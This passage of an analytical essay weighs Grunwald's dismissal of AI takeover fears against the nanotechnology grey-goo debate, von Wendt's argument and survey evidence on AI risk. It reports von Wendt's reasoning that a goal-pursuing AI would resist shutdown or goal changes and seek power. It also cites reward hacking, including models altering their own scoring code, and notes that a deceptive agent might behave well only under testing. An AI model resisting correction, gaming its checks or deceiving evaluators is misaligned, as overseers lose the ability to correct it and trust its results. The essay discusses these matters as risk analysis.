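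Grunwald's interest in large stories about technology extends well beyond those told by transhumanists. In his later work, he distinguishes digitalisation as a process, which researchers can observe in workplaces or public communication, from digitalisation as a narrative. He opens *The information society*, his 2021 reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, by describing Floridi's position as a "grand narrative". Floridi holds that digitalisation is more than another wave of mechanisation, like those of coal and steel, and that it creates a need for new philosophical foundations for politics.

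### Gradual disruption

In August 2023, nine months after the public began using ChatGPT, the Munich economic institute ifo published several short essays on AI in its journal. Grunwald's essay, *Allmähliche Disruptionen mit KI?* ("Gradual Disruptions with AI?", 2023), begins with the apocalyptic fears then in the news. He mentions two "martial" memoranda in which leading experts, among others, demanded a worldwide moratorium on AI development. He presumably meant the open letter of March 2023 and the statement of May 2023. Only the letter included a call for a pause, which was to last at least six months and apply only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. The statement was a single sentence about making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

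Grunwald wanted to draw attention to "gradual disruption", his term for a break that people prepare slowly and without noticing, whereas a disruption is normally sudden, like a pandemic or the outbreak of a war. For example, a bridge can carry traffic for decades while the traffic wears it out, then suddenly collapse. Factories and households spent decades releasing the gases that damaged the ozone layer before anyone saw the effect.

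Grunwald later called such processes an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma. Suspicion alone does not justify expensive measures or limits on freedom. While people wait for better data, each side accuses the other of exaggerating or playing things down.

Grunwald (2024) expanded the idea in *Understanding the Digital Transformation*, where he describes dependence as the clearest case. Cashless payment began as an extra option, but as it spreads, shops and banks give up cash and it becomes the only one. If the internet then fails, nobody can buy anything. Grunwald calls total dependence a latent disruption, because the conditions for damage already exist and need only a trigger, such as a large hacker attack. He thinks many societies have probably become this dependent already. AI makes the problem worse in two ways that he described in 2023. Many AI systems are black boxes, so people cannot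 easily take over when they fail, and people who no longer practise a skill lose it.

This is the most convincing part of his account, because one can see that a society without cash depends on its networks without having a theory of machine intelligence. It is also the closest to his daily work. In 2011 his office at the Bundestag published a study of what would happen in a long and widespread power cut, which he cites in the 2024 paper.

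He also worries that people may have to adapt to machines. Engineers promise the opposite, but in a factory or in traffic it may be safer and cheaper to make people behave in ways that machines can read. Each step is reasonable, but together they could turn a society that values individual freedom into one under close control. In 2023 he also raises a concern about responsibility, which is not among his main examples in 2024. When an automated system stands between a person and the result, responsibility moves from, say, the driver to programmers, managers and regulators, and may end up with nobody.

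Grunwald also wrote in 2023 that AI was developing too fast for analysis, advice and regulation to always keep up. Walter (2023) gives an example in *How to Tame a Dragon*, published in the same issue of the journal. The European Commission presented its first draft of the AI Act in the spring of 2021, and the EU's institutions were still negotiating over it in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime. Grunwald, who advises parliament, worries that competition will eventually leave no time for reflection at all.

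Grunwald's argument about the "loss of the future" is weaker. He argues that AI systems learn from past data, so their predictions impose old patterns on a future that ought to stay open. But this limit isn't peculiar to AI, since Grunwald himself argued in a 2006 essay that every forecaster has only today's knowledge to work with. Some AI systems also don't learn from records of what people did before. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and found strategies that surprised grandmasters. The real danger is that a bank or a police force will treat a prediction from old data as a fact about a person.

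Grunwald presents all of this as possibility, not prediction, but he gives one case that he believes has already happened. Around 2000 many people expected the internet to strengthen democracy, and by 2023 they associated it with manipulation, fake news and hate speech. Expectations did change, but he offers no evidence in the essay for how much social media have damaged democracy, and researchers disagree about it.

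Grunwald insists that the causes lie in human behaviour. People get used to what is comfortable. Many also trust a computed result more than an experienced expert, which psychologists call automation bias. He writes that people thereby deprive themselves of autonomy. He recommends watching for early signs, keeping reserves and backup systems, and having a plan B.

### Why he dismisses a takeover

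Grunwald spends little time in the 2023 essay on the fear that AI could seize power. He considers this fear baseless because AI has no self-awareness, will or intentions. It calculates, and what people call its decisions are the results of statistical analysis.

Grunwald's argument is too quick. A few pages earlier, Walter, an economist then writing his doctorate at Grunwald's university, sets out the opposing case without relying on consciousness. He says most researchers think a machine could have human-like intelligence, and that a system with human-like planning abilities might go on improving itself, with or without human help. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system more intelligent than its makers acts in line with human values. Walter thought the probability of a catastrophe was still small, but he found the arguments at least consistent. To answer them, Grunwald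 would have to show that a machine without a will cannot effectively pursue a harmful course of action, even though chess programs win games without one.

Walter also describes how such a system could arise without anyone wanting it. Many developers each make an improvement that makes sense for them, and none of them considers the combined effect. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. It has all the features Grunwald looks for in a gradual disruption, including human causes, slow growth and the risk that people notice too late. Grunwald could have added loss of control to his own list without changing anything he says about determinism.

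Grunwald applies different standards to a slow loss of freedom and an AI takeover. He examines the first as a possibility, on weak evidence and as a precaution, but rejects the second because of what AI is. He justifies the difference by saying that the slow dangers come from people, while a takeover would come from the machine. Walter's example shows that the two can't be separated so neatly.

### Where nanotechnology comes in

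Grunwald rarely compares AI with nanotechnology explicitly in these texts. In the Munich lecture he mentions nanotechnology once, listing it with biotechnology, digital technology and brain research as fields from which people hoped for human enhancement. He treats that hope as the earlier wave and AI as the later one. This is the closest he comes to a comparison, and it concerns the converging technologies of the NBIC report more than Drexler's assembler. He doesn't say that the nanotechnology visions failed and that the AI visions will therefore fail too. The 2023 essay doesn't mention nanotechnology.

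Grunwald's methods, however, are familiar from his work on nanotechnology. He admitted in Munich that the stories of replacement might strike many people as odd or even cranky, but said they were worth studying because the media and opinion polls showed how much response they found. He had given a similar reason in 2004 for studying visions of nanotechnology. He also examines how the stories portray teachers and judges, and finds in them a low opinion of human beings. This is hermeneutic analysis, although he doesn't use the term there.

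Grunwald also returns to his old dispute with Nordmann in the 2024 paper. He cites Nordmann's essay on speculative nanoethics for the view that ethicists should hold back until they know more, and rejects it because the possible harm from gradual disruption is too great. He then concedes that a mere suspicion does not justify spending much money or attention, which is much of what Nordmann had said. He also writes that he will consider only whether such disruptions are possible, not how probable they are, although in 2010 he had agreed with his critics that advice based on possibility alone is worthless. He avoids open contradiction because the paper gives hardly any advice and is meant only to make people aware of the dangers.

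Grunwald uses the ozone hole and climate change, where the harm turned out to be real, as precedents for the dangers of AI. He does not compare superintelligence to grey goo, or the AI experts who signed the 2023 letter to Bill Joy, in the lecture or in the essays of 2023 and 2024.

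## Is nanotechnology a good guide to AI?

Grunwald never compared superintelligence with grey goo, but other writers have. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, the science writer Philip Ball finds the fears Joy expressed in 2000 remarkably similar to those of Silicon Valley leaders who now warn that AI may surpass people and decide they are expendable. He recalls that AI seemed to be making little progress at the end of the twentieth century, so people looked to nanotechnology for both utopia and catastrophe. In 2005 Kurzweil promised that in the 2020s, devices based on nanotechnology would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. Most of that decade has passed, and nobody has built such a device. This is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's other dates, but a weaker reason to distrust people whose fears of AI rest on different reasoning.

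Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley drew another lesson, about public engagement, in a 2023 commentary for *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarised in The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*. In their account, nanotechnology did well in the United States because officials, scientists and companies listened early to non-experts, including activists and teachers. They saw AI policy as much more closed, since the White House was consulting the heads of AI companies and the Senate was hearing mostly technical experts. They mention grey goo as nanotechnology's own existential risk, but they don't conclude that the fears about AI are baseless.

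Maynard co-chaired a government working group on the risks of nanotechnology, so he is partly judging his own work. He was less satisfied in 2008, when he said of the effort to get nanotechnology right that "we are not there yet" in *Nanotechnology: Learning From Past Mistakes*. In the same piece, a colleague complained that the public was not fully engaged.

Klaessig (2021) compared AI with nanotechnology and biotechnology in more detail in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*. He had represented a chemical company on committees that defined nanotechnology for industry. He found that AI resembled each technology on four of seven points. Like nanotechnology, AI came with sweeping promises and was likely to create new markets. Its origins were closer to those of biotechnology, because many separate people and firms developed it, whereas the American government had launched nanotechnology as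 a programme. In regulation it resembled neither, since nobody yet knew which agencies would judge it. These ratings are Klaessig's own judgements, made before ChatGPT and with driverless cars as his main example.

Klaessig is well informed about how the promises arose. In 1999 Mihail Roco, later co-editor of the NBIC report, had five months to persuade five or six government agencies to make nanotechnology a top priority. He offered each agency a surprise, such as rockets 30 percent lighter for NASA, because people are not interested in mere improvement. Klaessig thinks this did little harm among officials who knew how budgets work. The trouble started when larger claims appeared in public speeches and the law.

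### Von Wendt's argument

The case against the comparison appeared in *TATuP*, the journal of Grunwald's own institute. In *Artificial intelligence out of control?* (2024), Reinhard Heil interviewed Karl von Wendt, who wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several companies and publishes novels as Karl Olsberg. Von Wendt defines an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions automatically and can get around every human attempt to correct or stop it.

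Von Wendt's argument starts from the problem of hiring a builder. The client finds it hard to say exactly what she wants, the builder may prefer to do as little as possible for the money, and the faults may appear only years later. Von Wendt expects these problems to be worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court. An AI that pursues any goal, and plans with a model of the world that includes itself, also has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal, since either would prevent it from succeeding. More power would help it with almost any goal. None of this requires consciousness, so it answers Grunwald's objection that AI has no will of its own.

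Von Wendt said his case rested on theory rather than on the technology of the day. Drexler's case for the assembler had also rested on theory. Von Wendt conceded that GPT-4 and Gemini, the leading models at the time, did not make and follow long-term plans. He still wanted developers to stop work on general AI until they knew how to control it, and to put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

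There is some experimental evidence on the builder problem. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI that the company had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because that scored more points. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some of the most advanced models had changed the code that scored their work. Cheating on a task is far from seizing power, but nobody ever had this much evidence about grey goo.

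Experts disagree about how worried to be about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so.

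### Whether the machine can exist

Drexler and Smalley argued about a machine that neither could test, whereas AI systems exist and other people can check what they do. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems in that year's contest for the world's best school students. One of the systems, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People can still disagree about whether AlphaProof understands mathematics, but that doesn't affect whether a checked proof is correct. A year later, another of the company's systems solved five of the six new problems, enough for a gold medal.

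METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) compared models released since 2019. It rated tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task models could complete in half of their attempts had doubled about every seven months. METR measured this rate in existing systems, whereas Drexler calculated a much faster doubling for replicators that nobody had built.

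In Field's survey, 42 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined it as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The current pace of AI progress makes that view hard to defend.

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology in India in the early 2010s, distinguishes the field's public image from its science. The image of tiny robots placing atoms was wrong, but the science succeeded without it. Chemists learned to make quantum dots (crystals whose colour depends on their size) and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. The essay also counts computer chips among nanotechnology's successes, which is generous, since the industry had been shrinking them for decades. Companies could drop the word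 "nano" and keep selling the products. The writer doubts that AI can shed its image so easily, because the chatbot that made the image convincing is also the product.

The same distinction applies to the dangers. Nobody needed a self-copying assembler to make a better television screen, so companies could profit from nanotechnology without building the machine people feared. But companies want to sell AI agents that can plan and act without help, and von Wendt is afraid of those same agents.

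Fears of nanotechnology and AI overlap in one scenario by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a hostile AI kills everyone with self-copying, solar-powered nanomachines. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, examines this scenario. If Smalley was right about chemistry, it probably fails. But the post also mentions pandemics and nuclear war, neither of which depends on Drexler's ideas.

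So there is no longer any doubt that people can build powerful AI, but it is still unclear whether they can control it. To find out, developers would have to test each new generation of agents for resistance to correction, with outsiders observing. If resistance grew with ability despite the best training, von Wendt would be largely right. If it stayed rare even in systems more capable than their overseers, that would support Grunwald's calm better than his argument about consciousness does. But an agent that is good at deception might behave well only while people are testing it.

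### Why the fear of grey goo faded

People may have stopped fearing grey goo because it was impossible, because researchers went in another direction, or because public debate and regulation dealt with the danger. Nobody has shown that it was impossible. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (August 2004) called the visions of devouring nanomachines "probably wide of the mark", and the evidence did not support a much stronger claim.

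There is better evidence that researchers pursued other work. Congress dropped the study of molecular manufacturing, chemists worked on particles and self-assembly, and Drexler gave up self-copying machines in 2004. Images of the field also changed. Nerlich (2018) recalls that nanobots dominated them around 2005, but when she searched a science picture library in 2018, she found some nanobots and also many nanoparticles and nanotubes. Urbanomic's *Parallel Minds* suggests that the public turned to AI partly because it seemed more likely to fulfil its founders' promises and threats. If so, some of the fear shifted to AI instead of disappearing.

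Regulators helped reduce the hype. Klaessig describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency judges a new chemical within 90 days, partly by comparing it with similar chemicals already on sale. This comparison was difficult for nanomaterials because the government's programme had advertised them as unique. For carbon nanotubes, the agency settled on practical measures such as protective equipment and limits on production. Standards committees dropped the words "unique" and "novel" from their definitions. The US drug regulator had received 359 applications for medicines containing nanomaterials by 2015, and Klaessig says companies sold such medicines successfully without reports of significant harm.

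All of this concerned particles and medicines. No regulator ever had a self-copying machine to examine, so regulation cannot explain why none appeared. The record of public debate is also mixed. Coenen (2022), in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, describes the dispute as most heated in France, with militant protests and bitter conflict over the official dialogues. Yet the controversy there had subsided by 2013. Maynard and Dudley may be right that engagement led to better rules for nanomaterials, but the fears seem to have faded with or without it.

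The change of path therefore explains most of what happened. The difficulty of building the assembler probably explains much of that change, since funders had little reason to back a machine that leading chemists thought unworkable. So nanotechnology's history gives us little reason to feel reassured about AI. The essay on nanotechnology as the AI of the 2000s puts American federal spending on the field at a little over $45 billion since 2001, spread over many kinds of research. It estimates that AI has received at least ten times as much, mostly from private sources, and a large part of that money goes to building more capable general systems.

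Only a serious, well-funded attempt to build an assembler could show whether the original fear was false. People were right to stop worrying if the attempt failed for the reasons Smalley gave, but if it succeeded, they had been lucky that nobody tried earlier. Comparing countries that held many public dialogues with those that held few would show how much the dialogues mattered.

### Distant dangers and present harms

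In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess risks, cites them among the critics who want to set aside the question of extinction. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* also complains about whom the press listens to. Few people took notice when Google forced out the researcher Timnit Gebru, who criticised discrimination and surveillance in its products, but the major news media praised the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's courage when he left Google and warned of AI's power.

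Heil put a harsher version to von Wendt, citing the German columnist Sascha Lobo's claim that AI companies benefit when people worry about speculative future risks and overlook present ones. Von Wendt said he would rather discuss arguments than motives. He was right that a company's interest in a warning doesn't make it false, but Lobo's claim is about which risks people pay attention to, and researchers can measure that.

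In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms or benefits, or read nothing. The doomsday headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and people in every group rated such harms as more likely than a catastrophe.

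One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the doomsday headlines expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. So they have good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers forget present harms. They did not study ministers, newspaper editors or research funders, whose limited time and money may force them to choose between subjects.

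The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as settling the matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The claim about institutions also depends on several steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines separately. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money draws effort away from present harms. There is also evidence against a large effect on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala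 and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

The evidence from nanotechnology on this question consists of people's accounts, not measurements. Drexler complained in 2004 that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from serious issues, by which he meant research paths and strategic competition. A Greenpeace campaigner in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) thought that "we probably lost ten years" by worrying about nanotechnology as a whole instead of working out which parts were dangerous. Grunwald's chronology suggests that Joy's warning of a remote catastrophe instead helped start the debate about nanoparticles. All three accounts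 could be right, since such fears may have distracted some people and drawn others into the debate.

Institutional records would provide better evidence. Researchers could count the grants, staff and parliamentary hearings that governments devoted to discrimination, surveillance and jobs before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They could then compare countries where the statement got much attention with countries where it got little. If work on present harms shrank where talk of extinction grew, the critics would have a strong case.

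### What one false alarm can prove

Grey goo may not have been a false alarm. Drexler's warning applied only if people built self-copying machines that could survive outdoors, and nobody did, so the warning was never tested. The expectation that such machines were coming did fail. Joy's warning is even harder to judge, because it also covered intelligent machines, and that question is still open. The American nanotechnology law of 2003 also listed AI that exceeds human capacity as a subject for ethical study. Citing the nanotechnology debate as a false alarm about AI's predecessor therefore ignores the parts of it that were about AI.

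Even if grey goo counts as a false alarm, one case can prove little. A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next alarm will be true by dividing the number of true alarms so far plus one by the total number of alarms plus two. Before any cases, this gives 1/2. After one false alarm, it gives 1/3. If the correct warnings about DDT, asbestos and the ozone layer count too, it gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. Neither figure should be used for AI, but the estimate depends heavily on which past alarms a person chooses to count.

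A past alarm is a better guide to a new one when both rest on the same reasoning. One expert in Field's survey made this objection to a text that extrapolated from the growth of computing power, and compared the text with Kurzweil's habit of expecting human-level intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. The criticism is fair for that kind of forecast, but it doesn't apply to von Wendt's argument about goals, which contains no dates or growth curves.

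Field also gave the experts one of four texts to read: Joy's essay, a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a more dramatic scenario, or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little for Field to be sure that the reading had any effect, and the results were similar for all four texts. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of Joy's essay.

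The size of the possible harm also matters, since a one percent chance of human extinction would deserve far more effort than a one percent chance of a failed product. But people could have made the same argument about grey goo in 2000, and they still would not have known how long to keep worrying. For that they needed evidence about the assembler itself, which never came.

Instead of arguing from single cases, a historian could collect many past alarms about technology, including forgotten ones, using selection rules set in advance. She could then check whether alarms came true more often when the technology already worked and when its own developers shared the fear. AI now meets both conditions, while grey goo met only the second, and only partly. If neither condition made a difference, the failure of the nanotechnology fears would be stronger evidence against fears about AI than it is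 now.
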